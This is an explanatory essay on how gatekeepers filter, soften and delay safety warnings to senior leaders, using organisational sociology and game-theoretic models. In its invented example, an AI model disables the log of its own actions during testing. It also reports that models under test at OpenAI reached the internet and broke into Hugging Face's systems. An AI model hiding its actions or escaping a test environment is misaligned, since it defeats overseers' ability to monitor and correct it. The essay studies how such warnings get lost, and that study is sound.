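# Gatekeepers around senior leaders and the escalation of safety concerns

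## Why senior leaders depend on gatekeepers, and how a warning can fail to reach them

In the study of organisations, a gatekeeper is a person or office that decides which people and messages reach a senior decision-maker. Chiefs of staff and private secretaries do this as part of their job. In the White House, the staff secretary decides which memos, briefing books and intelligence reports reach the president, and when. Middle managers also act as gatekeepers, usually without the title, when they choose what to put in a report to their boss. People who run large organisations therefore learn most of what they know, including what they know about danger, at second or third hand.

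In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company is testing a model two weeks before its release. In 4 of 200 test runs, the model switches off the log that records its own actions. The engineer writes to a manager that the model turned off its own log, that nobody can explain it, and that the release should wait until somebody can. The manager tells the safety lead that the team has seen "logging anomalies" in 2% of runs and is looking into them. The safety lead asks the chief executive's chief of staff for half an hour before the release decision. The chief of staff has eleven such requests and time for three. The safety lead gets ten minutes the following week and a line in the chief executive's briefing that reads "one open item on logging".

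Everyone in this chain was escalating, which means passing a concern up to someone with the authority to act on it. The word is common at AI companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints. The chief of staff was also filtering, or selecting which messages go further. Although nobody lied, the manager and the chief of staff introduced distortion, a change in a message's content, certainty or urgency. The manager's version kept the rate but left out the advice to wait and the fact that the model itself had done the switching off. The briefing left out the rate as well.

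The chief of staff's desk is an information bottleneck. Most messages to a leader must pass through it, so one person's choices shape what the leader knows. A direct channel avoids the usual gatekeepers, for example through an address that lets staff write to a board member. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and combines ordinary escalation with direct channels. Evaluators would first take a significant concern to a designated senior employee responsible for safety. If the concern was particularly serious or stayed unresolved, they would bypass this gatekeeper and take it to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government.

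The term "gatekeeper" goes back to wartime research on what American families ate. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, the psychologist Kurt Lewin described how food moves step by step to the table through channels such as shopping, gardening and canning, with somebody at each step letting it through or keeping it out. He argued that to understand a channel, one has to study the categories that person thinks in and the values behind their choices. He also noticed that the pressures on an item can reverse once it has passed the gate. A high price makes a housewife reluctant to buy a piece of meat, but after she has bought it, the same price makes her take care that nobody wastes it. Similarly, a safety lead may hesitate to use up goodwill by asking for a meeting, but once the meeting is booked, the goodwill used to get it is a reason to use the meeting well.

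### Why leaders cannot simply read everything

Letting the engineer and everyone else write straight to the chief executive does not work, and the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard explanation. Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden falls on the reader. In the extracts collected in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), Simon describes asking friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it, and says the answer usually alarmed them.

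His example from government was a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers. In the story, which Caulfield (2018) quotes in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, nobody seems to have asked whether the officials receiving the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could handle the larger volume.

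Simon concluded from this that adding a unit to an organisation relieves the others only if the unit "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A chief of staff who reads forty memos and passes on five meets this test, but a safety office that forwards everything it receives and adds its own weekly bulletin fails it, even if the bulletin is good. Each layer of staff a company adds makes the overload worse. A chief executive without filters would still end up filtering, by reading whatever happened to be at the top of the pile.

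*Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, surveys later research that built on this idea. In this tradition, organisations have stable structures because human minds are limited, and the layout of communication channels determines what information reaches whom. The survey includes a 1958 study in which Dearborn and Simon showed that industrial executives notice the aspects of a situation that relate to their own department. Even an honest gatekeeper's filtering is therefore biased towards their department's concerns. A product chief who reads "one open item on logging" will probably see a risk to the schedule, where a security chief might see a model concealing its actions.

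The other finding is about management by exception, in which routine figures are used to direct managers to whatever is out of line. This saves managers a lot of attention and works well for dangers that already have a number and a threshold. The engineer's figure of two per cent looks small, but it has no threshold to be compared with, because no one at the invented company has ever decided how often a model may switch off its own log.

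Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed Simon's talk at the same event, thought Simon valued leanness too much. As Caulfield summarises the argument, Deutsch held that organisations need some redundancy and a less hierarchical flow of information, so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate something relevant. But overlapping routes use up the attention Simon wanted to save, and a direct channel that everyone uses soon becomes another inbox that somebody has to sort. There is no general rule for how much duplicate traffic a leader should accept to catch the rare message that the ordinary route would lose, because it depends on how much harm losing that message could do.

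### What a gatekeeper can do to a warning

A gatekeeper can stop a warning, delay it, soften it, or send it to people who cannot act on it. They may do any of these for innocent or self-interested reasons. The table gives examples of each from the invented company.

| Effect | What happens | Innocent motive | Self-interested motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The manager never mentions the four runs to the safety lead | Believes the test software is faulty, as it was last month | Approved the test plan and would look careless |
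| Delay | The chief of staff puts the meeting off until next week | Wants a repeat test first, to avoid a false alarm | Hopes the release will go ahead before the meeting |
| Soften | "Turned off its own log" becomes "logging anomalies" | Needs one line that a busy reader will take in | Does not want to be the person who brings bad news |
| Misdirect | The safety lead's note goes to the team that maintains the logging software | Reads the problem as an ordinary bug | Knows that the team has no say over the release |

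Most of these failures are useful services that have gone wrong. Misdirection is routing with a bad result, and softening often begins as an honest summary. Huber's 1982 review, *Organizational Information Systems*, describes four things that organisations do to messages all the time. They route a message to a few units, which spares everyone else. They summarise it, ideally without changing its meaning. They delay it because other messages have higher priority, which in many cases helps the whole organisation. And they modify it, which in Huber's usage means distorting its meaning, because of people's limited understanding or their motives. Huber writes that such changes can be "conscious or unconscious, well-intended or malicious".

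A delayed warning is therefore poor evidence of the gatekeeper's motive. A manager who is waiting for a repeat test and one who hopes the release date will pass both hold the warning back. Their next steps are better evidence, because the careful manager sets a date for the repeat test and tells both the engineer and the safety lead that something is pending. Some motives also fit neither category. For example, a chief of staff who delays a warning to spare an exhausted chief executive one more meeting gains little personally.

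The distinction still has practical uses. A better summary template, with a required line for the original author's recommendation, would help the honest manager in the example, but it would do much less about a manager who fears losing a bonus.

### Five stages at which a warning can fail

Gatekeepers control only part of a warning's route. Someone has to notice the danger, someone has to report it, the people in between have to pass it on, and the leader has to take it in and act. Deutsch divided attention into a similar series of steps. In Caulfield's summary, they are recognising that something deserves a look, tracking and interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result.

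At the first stage, the four runs might go unread in a spreadsheet with thousands of other results, or the engineer might see them and take them for a glitch. A reporting channel doesn't help here, because nobody has yet recognized a problem to report.

A failure to send a warning is harder to notice. An engineer may see the danger and say nothing, perhaps because they doubt the result, fear blame, or assume a colleague has already spoken up. The people above them cannot tell this silence from the absence of a problem, so a company that judges its safety by the number of reports it receives will think it is safer than it is.

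The gatekeepers act at the third stage, where small changes add up. If a manager drops one detail and a chief of staff drops another, each could defend the edit, but the line that remains would alarm no one.

A leader can receive a warning without taking it in. The chief executive may open the briefing, read "one open item on logging" between two items about sales, and forget it by lunch, even though the company's files will show that the warning arrived. A meeting can fail in the same way if the safety lead spends eight of the ten minutes on background.

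In the last stage, the chief executive may understand the problem and release the model on schedule anyway, or may order a delay that nobody carries out. The chief executive may also look into the matter and correctly find that it is harmless, a possibility that is easy to forget after an accident.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show why it helps to distinguish the stages at which a warning can fail. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In that case a team had noticed the activity, and the failure came at a later stage. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI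 had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. On this account, a single incident involved failures at both the first and last stages.

### Who has to hear it

"The leader" is usually several people. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the chief executive and a few senior executives normally decide whether to release a model, a committee of safety staff advises them, and the board of directors oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI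 was rewriting that framework by August 2026, but under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the advisory group still helps review decisions and the board committee still helps oversee them. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only where the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems already pose similar risks.

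The same executive can therefore be both a decision-maker and a gatekeeper. Directors do not sit in on model testing and get much of what they know about it from the executives they oversee, so a warning that has reached the chief executive may still depend on the chief executive to reach the board.

### Blocked, or heard and rejected

A warning is blocked when gatekeepers stop it, or strip it of its meaning, before it reaches anyone with the authority to act on it. It is heard and rejected when someone with that authority understands it and decides against it. People say the company "ignored" the warning in both cases, but the remedies differ. A direct channel to the chief executive might get a blocked warning through, but it won't help one that the chief executive has already read and turned down, which needs better evidence or someone else with the power to overrule the decision.

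DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes a warning that executives refused rather than ignored. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A spokesman told the Times that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. No gatekeeper kept this warning from the executives who replied, but their reply doesn't show whether it also reached the chief executive or the board.

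Softened warnings are the hardest to classify. Suppose the chief executive in the invented company reads "one open item on logging" and approves the release. She has rejected the softened message, but she never saw the engineer's warning, so by the definition above that warning was blocked. If the safety lead had shown her the engineer's original email and she had still approved the release, the warning would count as heard and rejected. Because a leader has reasons after an accident to say she never knew, and her staff have reasons to say they told her, an investigator needs the words that reached her and any reply she gave to tell the cases apart.

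## Sociological theories of filtering and control of access

Between 1954 and 1972 several sociologists and economists, and one German jurist, tried to explain why the people at the top of an organisation see a different picture from the people at the bottom. They disagree about whether the distortion starts with the motives of the people who pass messages on, the positions those people hold, or the form that reports have to take, and the answer affects the choice of remedy.

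### Conclusions travel and the evidence stays behind

People can filter information without any bad motive. In *Organizations* (first published in 1958), March and Simon (1993) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusion without the evidence. For example, a laboratory might report that a part is sound without passing on its readings.

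Because jobs are specialised, most information enters an organisation at one point, and the person working there is often the only one who sees the evidence directly. Everyone further along has to work from that person's summary. They can check whether it is consistent with itself and with other reports, but otherwise they must largely accept it as it stands, based on how much they trust the source and what they know of the source's biases. Whoever writes the next summary then treats the first one as fact. In the invented company, the engineer knew that nobody could explain the four runs. The safety lead, who read that the team was "looking into" some anomalies, could not tell whether they were unexplained or just needed a routine repair.

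March and Simon also argued that information is harder to communicate when it doesn't fit an organisation's existing categories. The more complex the evidence and the poorer the available language, the closer to the source people summarise it. Someone fairly junior is therefore likely to label an unfamiliar danger, and has to choose from the company's existing labels, which include "logging anomaly" but may not include "model concealing its actions".

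Absorbing uncertainty also gives people influence, since their conclusions become the starting point for other people's decisions. March and Simon noted that some people do it on purpose, because colleagues who can't check a confident statement of fact will often accept it. But organisations also need it, because departments' plans would not fit together if each made its own sales forecast. Companies therefore commonly settle on one official figure, even when they know it is shaky. Simon later recommended summaries as the cure for overload because they save a leader's attention, but summarising also removes the doubt.

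Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, analysed citations and texts and found that the concepts in March and Simon's book still resonate with scholars from different schools of thought. This finding shows that the book is useful to researchers, but not how often uncertainty absorption hides something a leader needed to know.

### Officials who pass up what favours them

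Gordon Tullock, an economist who had served as an American diplomat in China, put more weight on ambition in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). He acknowledged innocent error too, and Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, an essay on his writings, quotes his phrase "whispering down the lane" for the way mistakes multiply as a message passes through more people. But he held that officials want promotion and prestige as much as anyone else does, and that concern for the public good is, in Econlib's summary, only one of their motives.

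Since superiors decide who gets promoted, officials who tell them what they want to hear have an advantage over blunt ones. Over the years, the blunt officials stay where they are or leave, and the senior posts fill with people practised at pleasing their superiors. A leader who replaces one flattering deputy will probably choose the next from the same pool. Because leaders can't control work they can't see, Tullock's main remedy was to give large bureaucracies less to do.

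Anthony Downs, another economist, developed a fuller version. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) defines an official as someone who works for a large organisation, depends on it for most of their income, is promoted on performance, and produces work that cannot be priced in a market. The definition covers some employees of profit-making companies as well as civil servants. A safety tester at an AI company would qualify, because customers buy the model, not the test results.

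Downs divided officials by what they want:

- Climbers want power, income and prestige.
- Conservers want to keep what they have, and so dislike change.
- Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy.
- Advocates are loyal to a wider policy or to an organisation, and defend it against outsiders.
- Statesmen are loyal to society as a whole, though they enjoy influence too.

Downs argued that all officials distort what they relay to their superiors, and that in many common conditions the distortions add up from level to level instead of cancelling out. The people at the top may end up with a picture that is too optimistic and reflects their own preconceptions and wishes. For example, a chief executive who is known to worry about security may hear too much about security and too little about everything else.

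Downs thought that duplicate channels and ways of bypassing the middle levels look inefficient but are necessary, because they let leaders check how much the official channels distort information. In his longer treatment, *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967), he added other methods. Leaders can keep the hierarchy flat. They can require reports in a fixed form that nobody on the way up may reword, although this loses whatever the form has no room for. They can also correct for bias, which is easier if they once held the jobs below them and remember how reports were slanted. However, leaders who do this may discount an honest warning along with the exaggerated ones.

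Two of his other observations help explain why leaders don't use these checks more. One is that senior officials value personal loyalty in their closest subordinates, since every top official has to do things that would be embarrassing if made public. A chief of staff chosen for discretion may not be the best person to bring in an awkward engineer. The other is that leaders fear thorough investigations by outsiders, because they know that much of what happens beneath them makes no sense given the organisation's stated goals.

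Self-interest can make reports more alarming as well as rosier. The economist Breton later assumed that bureaucrats want their own bureau to grow relative to others, and that they withhold or alter information so that their superiors think well of them. A department that wants more money may gain more from an alarming report than from a calm one. One of Downs's zealots might also overstate a danger out of sincere conviction. Downs drew his conclusions from an assumption about motives, and the 1964 paper lists them as hypotheses without data.

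### Wilensky on hierarchy, specialisation and centralisation

The sociologist Harold Wilensky agreed that motives matter, but he traced them to how organisations are structured. In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), he used "intelligence" to mean all the technical and political information that decisions require, most of it not secret. He counted a case as an intelligence failure only if the relevant message was somewhere in the system and the intended receiver was in a position to act on it.

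Hierarchy does damage because organisations control their members through status and promotion. When superiors use a report to judge its writer, the writer has a reason to make it look good. Subordinates can do this because they often know things that nobody else does. Wilensky's examples include machinists who invented better cutting tools and hid them from management to keep control of their pace of work. Superiors have their own reasons not to listen, such as the belief that experts should advise and never decide. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post based partly on the book's third chapter, gives his example of Pearl Harbor, where subordinate officers saw and understood warning signs that did not reach the Army and Navy chiefs. Wilensky thought the worst structure for information was a tall pyramid that narrows sharply at the top, and that the best would be flat, with a bulge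 of well-informed specialists in the middle.

He suspected that specialisation blocks even more information than hierarchy does. Competing departments withhold information that might help each other. Specialists may also know too little about a leader's problem to see which of their findings are relevant. Yet rivalry can be useful, because departments that disagree can present a leader with opposing cases, provided the leader doesn't make them agree on a joint recommendation first.

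Centralising knowledge and leaving it scattered both cause problems. A central office has too few people, who are too far from events and have too much to read. If knowledge stays scattered, too many units hold pieces of it, and they delay decisions while they consult one another. Many people concluded from Pearl Harbor that the United States needed a central intelligence agency, but Wilensky pointed out that the country had one when it launched the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He also pointed out that an agreed central estimate can hide strong disagreement while making everyone feel well informed.

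Reorganising can therefore reduce distortion but not eliminate it. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence* (2010) quotes Wilensky as writing that after even the most thorough reform "the basic sources of distortion remain in some degree". Organisations need specialists for difficult work, a hierarchy to control staff, and a centre to coordinate them, so none can give up these sources of distortion.

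Wilensky drew on a 1954 study of the accounting departments of seven companies with several factories each. The best results came when accountants worked in the factories, under the factory manager, but depended on the accounting department at headquarters for promotion. They were close enough to the work to know which records to trust, and their careers did not depend on pleasing the manager whose figures they reported. The same arrangement would put safety testers inside product teams and leave their promotion to the head of safety.

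Wilensky and Downs disagree about time pressure. Downs expected haste to produce narrower policies that took less account of uncertainty. Wilensky argued that urgency can improve a decision, because leaders stop caring about rank and talk to whoever knows most. He compared the slow, rank-conscious planning of the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers argued as equals and considered a wide range of options. Two episodes are too few to settle the disagreement. The missile crisis was also urgent because of the danger itself, whereas a release date gives people a reason to spend less time examining a danger, which is closer to the case Downs had in mind.

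### Power at the door

Gatekeepers don't need high rank to have power. In a 1962 article, the sociologist Mechanic asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and even prison inmates can have so much power over people who formally outrank them. He argued that power comes from access to, and control over, information, people and "instrumentalities", such as equipment and money. Subordinates gain this control by staying a long time, holding a central position, being hard to replace and putting effort into work that their superiors find dull.

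One of his examples was a mental hospital. The ward physicians changed often and disliked administration, so the attendants took on some of their duties and in return got a say in decisions about patients. If a physician broke the bargain, the attendants could withhold information the physician needed. Physicians gave them this power gradually, without anyone planning it, because it saved work, much as a busy chief executive lets an assistant take over the calendar.

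Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended its rule in print, made a more sweeping argument in a short dialogue on power published in 1954. He argued that even an absolute ruler is only one person and has to rely on other people's reports and advice, and that anyone who supplies them gains a share in the ruler's power. An antechamber of indirect influence therefore forms in front of every room where someone holds power. Ministers and generals wait in it, but so do confessors, doctors, secretaries and mistresses. Schmitt thought that no constitution or reorganisation could abolish it, and that a leader who cleared out one antechamber would soon have another.

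Schmitt also claimed that access matters more as power becomes more concentrated. When one person decides everything, people compete more fiercely and less openly for a few minutes with that person. The ruler also becomes more isolated, and eventually reaches only the people in the antechamber. One of Schmitt's examples was Otto von Bismarck's fall in 1890. Bismarck insisted on an old order that required Prussian ministers to go through him to report to the king, and Wilhelm II would not accept it.

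*In the Antechamber of Power* (2023) traces this literary image through the writings of Friedrich Schiller, Franz Kafka and Walter Benjamin. Schmitt offered vivid cases but no systematic comparison. His first claim is close to a truism, since every leader has limited time. His second can be tested, because it implies that people fight harder over access to a chief executive who decides alone than to one who shares decisions with a committee.

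### Who told the board about the computers

In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), Andrew Pettigrew studied this kind of power by examining how a large English firm chose its computers. The firm made four computer purchases between 1957 and 1968, and several manufacturers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. Pettigrew combined interviews and observation inside the firm with company documents, so he did not have to rely on what people remembered afterwards.

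The central figure was a manager Pettigrew called Jim Kenny. Kenny's systems analysts and programmers disagreed about which manufacturer to choose. The directors had to approve the purchase but could not judge the technical case. Kenny stood between the specialists, the manufacturers and the board, and most of what the directors learned about the choice came through him. Pettigrew found that Kenny gave them favourable information about the machine he preferred and negative information about what his opponents wanted. The firm bought the machine Kenny preferred.

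It is hard to say how much of this the filtering caused. The directors also trusted Kenny and might have followed his advice even if they had heard everyone. His choice may also have been a good one. Pettigrew could show that the specialists who disagreed with Kenny had no comparable way to put their case to the board. Kenny had both a motive and the position to filter information, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two.

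### The case for having a gatekeeper

A board might want a gatekeeper like Kenny when several manufacturers are competing for a contract. These manufacturers had unequal access to influential people in the firm. Without a gatekeeper, each would have tried to reach the directors directly, and the contract might have gone to the one with the best salesman.

Downs proposed a law that requests for free services always rise until they exhaust the provider's capacity. The provider then introduces what Downs called "quasi-prices", such as long delays, lengthy forms and demands for favours. Leaders' time is free to the people who ask for it, so a chief of staff who makes them wait a week is imposing a quasi-price. The wait protects the leader from trivial requests, but it favours persistent people over people with important news. An engineer who has never asked for a meeting may give up sooner than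 a sales director who asks every month.

A good gatekeeper can improve on first-come, first-served access. If the chief of staff shows each proposal to the departments that oppose it before the leader reads it, nobody can win a decision through a private conversation. Bismarck made a similar and reasonable argument that a minister responsible for the government's policy can hardly answer for it if the king settles it with somebody else.

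The need to protect leaders from overload and lobbying justifies choosing which messages reach them and keeping summaries short. It is a weaker reason for sending a summary without the original message. The chief of staff at the invented company could have attached the engineer's email to the line about logging, and it would have taken the chief executive's time only if she chose to open it.

### Motive, position or form

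The table shows where each writer locates the source of distortion and what an investigator with access to an organisation's files should find if that writer is right.

| Writer | Where distortion starts | What the files should show |
|---|---|---|
| March and Simon | The form of reports | Doubts and evidence disappear from good and bad news alike |
| Tullock and Downs | Motive | Messages change in the direction that helps the sender |
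| Wilensky | Motives that the structure creates | Failures increase with the number of ranks and departments involved |
| Mechanic and Schmitt | Position | A new person in the same post soon has the same influence |
| Pettigrew | Position, used with a motive | The board hears mostly what the person in the middle prefers |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later developed the idea of structural secrecy from a study of NASA. Her idea is similar to Wilensky's but puts less emphasis on self-interest.

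These explanations can all be true of the same message. Every summary leaves out some evidence, whoever writes it. The writer's motives influence what is left out, and the writer's position determines whether anyone else can restore it. On this reading, the form of reports is the best place to start looking, because it affects honest organisations as well as dishonest ones. But it can't explain why Kenny's reports consistently favoured his own choice, since the need to be brief would not have that effect.

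Seeing how the manager passes on reassuring messages would help most in telling the theories apart. Suppose the engineer had found weak evidence that the model was safe, with as many doubts as there were about the four runs. If the manager also cut those doubts and turned "probably safe" into "safe", the form of the report is the likely cause. If the manager kept every doubt about the good result but dropped the alarming details of the bad one, motive is more likely. To test whether the manager's position is the cause, the company could give the job to someone with no stake in the release and see whether the safety lead learns any more than before.

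Inquiries usually begin with a disaster and work back through the warnings that failed. They show how managers edited bad news, but they rarely collect evidence of how the same managers edited good news. To compare the two, an investigator would also need the good news those managers handled in the same months, including all the drafts that nobody had reason to complain about.

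## Mathematical models of messages passed through intermediaries

Sociologists have explained why messages change as they move up an organisation, but not how much they change or whether a leader would do better with more or fewer gatekeepers. Economists and game theorists have built models that give numerical answers to both questions. These answers depend on the models' assumptions. The most important is usually independence, meaning that one person's mistake about a warning makes the next person's mistake no more or less likely.

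### Losses along a chain

Suppose each layer of management passes on a share *r* of the content it receives. After *n* layers, the share that reaches the leader is *r* to the power *n*. If six layers each pass on half, 1.6% reaches the leader. This probably underestimates how much content survives repeated summarizing, because it assumes that every layer removes the same share. In the invented company, the manager's first rewrite removed the most important content, and there was little left to cut from "one open item on logging".

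The same formula works for whole warnings if *r* is the chance that a layer passes a warning on. With five layers and *r* = 0.8, only about 33% of warnings reach the leader, even though each manager passes on four in five of those they receive.

This result assumes that the managers judge warnings independently. If all five instead find the same four in five warnings serious and the rest trivial, 80% arrive. However, the missing fifth is then always the same kind of warning, perhaps the kind for which the company has no label, and adding more readers with the same training would not get any of those warnings through.

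A direct channel can help even if it usually fails. Suppose it delivers a warning with probability 0.3. The chain and the channel both fail with probability 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.47, so the warning now gets through with probability 0.53. That is slightly better than removing two of the five layers, which would give 0.51. To match it without the channel, the company would have to raise every manager's pass rate from 0.80 to 0.88.

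The combined figure also depends on how independent the channel is of the chain. It stays at 0.33 if the channel delivers only warnings that the chain would also deliver, and rises to 0.63 if the channel delivers only warnings that the chain loses. A company can therefore gain more by having someone outside the chain read the channel's warnings than by making the channel more efficient. Engineers who doubt their own results are harder to help, because they will probably use neither route.

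### What a good filter is worth

A leader without gatekeepers would also miss most warnings. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive each week, five of them matter, and the leader has time to read 20. If she picks 20 at random, she will find an average of 0.1 important messages a week, or one every ten weeks.

If a gatekeeper passes on 80% of the real warnings and 1.6% of everything else, the leader gets four real warnings and about 16 other messages, which is as much as she can read. The gatekeeper loses one real warning in five, but the leader still reads forty times as many as she would without the gatekeeper. Investigators working back from an accident would probably notice only the lost warning.

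Most of this gain comes from rejecting the unimportant messages. If the gatekeeper passed on 10% of them instead of 1.6%, the four real warnings would arrive among about 100 others. A leader who read 20 of these at random would find 0.8 real warnings on average.

The comparison overstates the gatekeeper's value in two ways. First, leaders don't read at random, because names and subject lines give them some guidance. Second, the 80% is an average, so a gatekeeper with a stake in the release date could pass on nearly every warning about office security and hardly any about the model, and still look accurate overall.

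### Missed warnings and false alarms

Anyone who screens messages can err by stopping a real warning or by passing on a false one. A stricter screener stops more real warnings and passes on fewer false ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines similar errors in choosing projects, where people sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can accept it.

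The same comparison applies to warnings. Suppose two screeners each independently pass 80% of real warnings and 20% of false ones. If both must approve a message before it reaches the leader, 64% of real warnings (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of false ones (0.2 × 0.2) get through. If either can approve it alone, a message is blocked only when both reject it, so 96% of real warnings and 36% of false ones get through.

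The table applies these rates to the leader with 1,000 messages, five of which matter. She has time to read 20, which she picks at random from those that reach her. The table also includes a committee of three such screeners that decides by majority.

| Rule | Real warnings passed | False ones passed | Messages reaching the leader | Real warnings she reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 0.80 | 0.20 | 203 | 0.4 |
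| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.04 | 43 | 1.5 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.36 | 363 | 0.3 |
| Two of three | 0.90 | 0.10 | 108 | 0.8 |

For the general inbox, the strict rule blocks the most real warnings, but the leader still sees the most under it, because the lenient rule passes more messages than she can read. Now suppose a separate safety channel receives 20 messages a week, five of them real warnings. The lenient rule would pass about ten messages, including an average of 4.8 real warnings, while the strict rule would pass about four, including an average of 3.2. She can easily read ten messages, so the same two screeners should be strict with the general inbox and lenient with the safety channel.

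If the leader could read everything, the choice between the rules would depend on how harmful it is to miss a real warning compared with reading a false one. Moving from the strict rule to the lenient one raises the pass rate by 0.32 for both real and false warnings. The general inbox has 199 unimportant messages for every important one, so the lenient rule is better only if missing a real warning does more than 199 times as much harm as reading a false one. That condition is not very demanding for a warning that a model is concealing its actions, because a few minutes of an executive's time is a small loss compared with a bad release.

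In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to committees and asked how large they should be and how much agreement they should require. The majority rule in the table makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single screener, but up to three people have to read each message. Sah and Stiglitz weighed this extra evaluation against the gain in accuracy.

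All these figures assume that the screeners make their mistakes independently. If two screeners have the same blind spots, "both" and "either" give the same result as one screener, 0.8 and 0.2. The figures also assume that the second screener judges the message afresh. If they pass it because a trusted colleague already has, the second screening adds no independent judgment.

### An aide who wants the risk to look lower

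In the models so far, nobody wants to change the message, but Downs thought that officials always do. A branch of game theory studies what a leader can still learn from someone with a known bias. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. The standard model is from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

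Suppose an aide knows the true risk of releasing a model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the leader knows only that every level is equally likely. The leader wants to set the level of caution equal to the risk. The aide wants it 0.05 lower, and the leader knows this. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the caution chosen and the caution they wanted.

The aide can't credibly report an exact number. If the leader believed him, he would report a true risk of 0.60 as 0.55. If she added 0.05 to correct for this, he would expect that and report 0.50. Under any code that lets her work out the exact risk, he gains by sending the message meant for a slightly lower one.

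The aide can, however, credibly report a broad category. Suppose the only available reports are "low", "medium" and "high", and the leader responds with caution levels of 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93, respectively. If the true risk is 0.60, the aide wants a caution level of 0.55. Reporting "low" would produce only 0.27, much less caution than even he wants, so he truthfully reports "medium".

Each boundary must fall where the aide is indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides, shows that each boundary in this case equals twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus four times the bias. Neighbouring categories therefore differ in width by 0.2 when the bias is 0.05. Wolitzky's sender wants a higher action and this aide wants a lower one, so the scale must be reversed, with the narrowest category at the top.

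With three categories, the widths are *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *w* is 0.13. From the top down, the cuts are at 0.87 and 0.53. Four categories would need *w* to be −0.05, which is impossible, so three is the maximum.

"Low" now covers any risk from 0 to 0.53, while "high" covers only 0.87 to 1, so a biased aide's reassurance is vaguer than his alarm. The leader can rely on a precise alarm because the aide would rather not have given it. When he says the risk is low, it could be 0.02 or 0.50, and he has no credible way to tell her which.

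The number of categories falls as the bias grows. A bias of 0.01 allows seven, and at 0.25 or more the aide can't say anything the leader should believe. Sobel (2007) adds in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that communication works only if senders with different information want different things. An aide who wants the release to go ahead whatever the risk would always send the same message.

Wolitzky describes a partial way around this. A seller has two goods and wants the buyer to purchase one, but doesn't care which. The seller can't credibly praise both goods but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an aide who always wants to release might honestly say which of two dangers is worse. Wolitzky warns that this kind of result may be fragile, because even a slight preference for one answer could determine what the sender says.

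Vagueness leaves both the aide and the leader worse off. With three categories, the leader's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she learned nothing. If she let the aide decide, her loss would be 0.0025, because his decision would always be off by exactly 0.05. The aide would also prefer this. But letting him decide is attractive only because in the model his bias is small, constant and known to her. A leader who had misjudged an aide's bias would not know how much she stood to lose by letting him decide.

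Three is also a maximum, not a prediction. Sobel points out in his notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the leader ignores the aide and the aide says nothing useful, even if the two want the same thing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof of the central theorem, but the theorem still holds, and they supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

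The result depends most heavily on the assumption that the leader can't check what the aide says. Suppose the aide can prove that the risk is no higher than its true level, for example by showing test results. An aide with a very safe model will do so. The leader then assumes that anyone who offers no proof has a riskier model, so the aide with the next safest model offers proof too, and so on until the leader can infer the risk in every case. Sobel's notes give the same argument in reverse, for a sender who wants the receiver to believe that the true value is high. They also show that the opposite ability creates no new equilibria, so it would not help if this aide could prove that the risk is at least some level. A leader therefore gains more by demanding evidence of safety and treating its absence as bad news than by waiting for someone to prove danger. This works only if she knows that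 the aide has the test results, because otherwise his silence could mean that nobody ran the tests.

### Passing the report through more biased people

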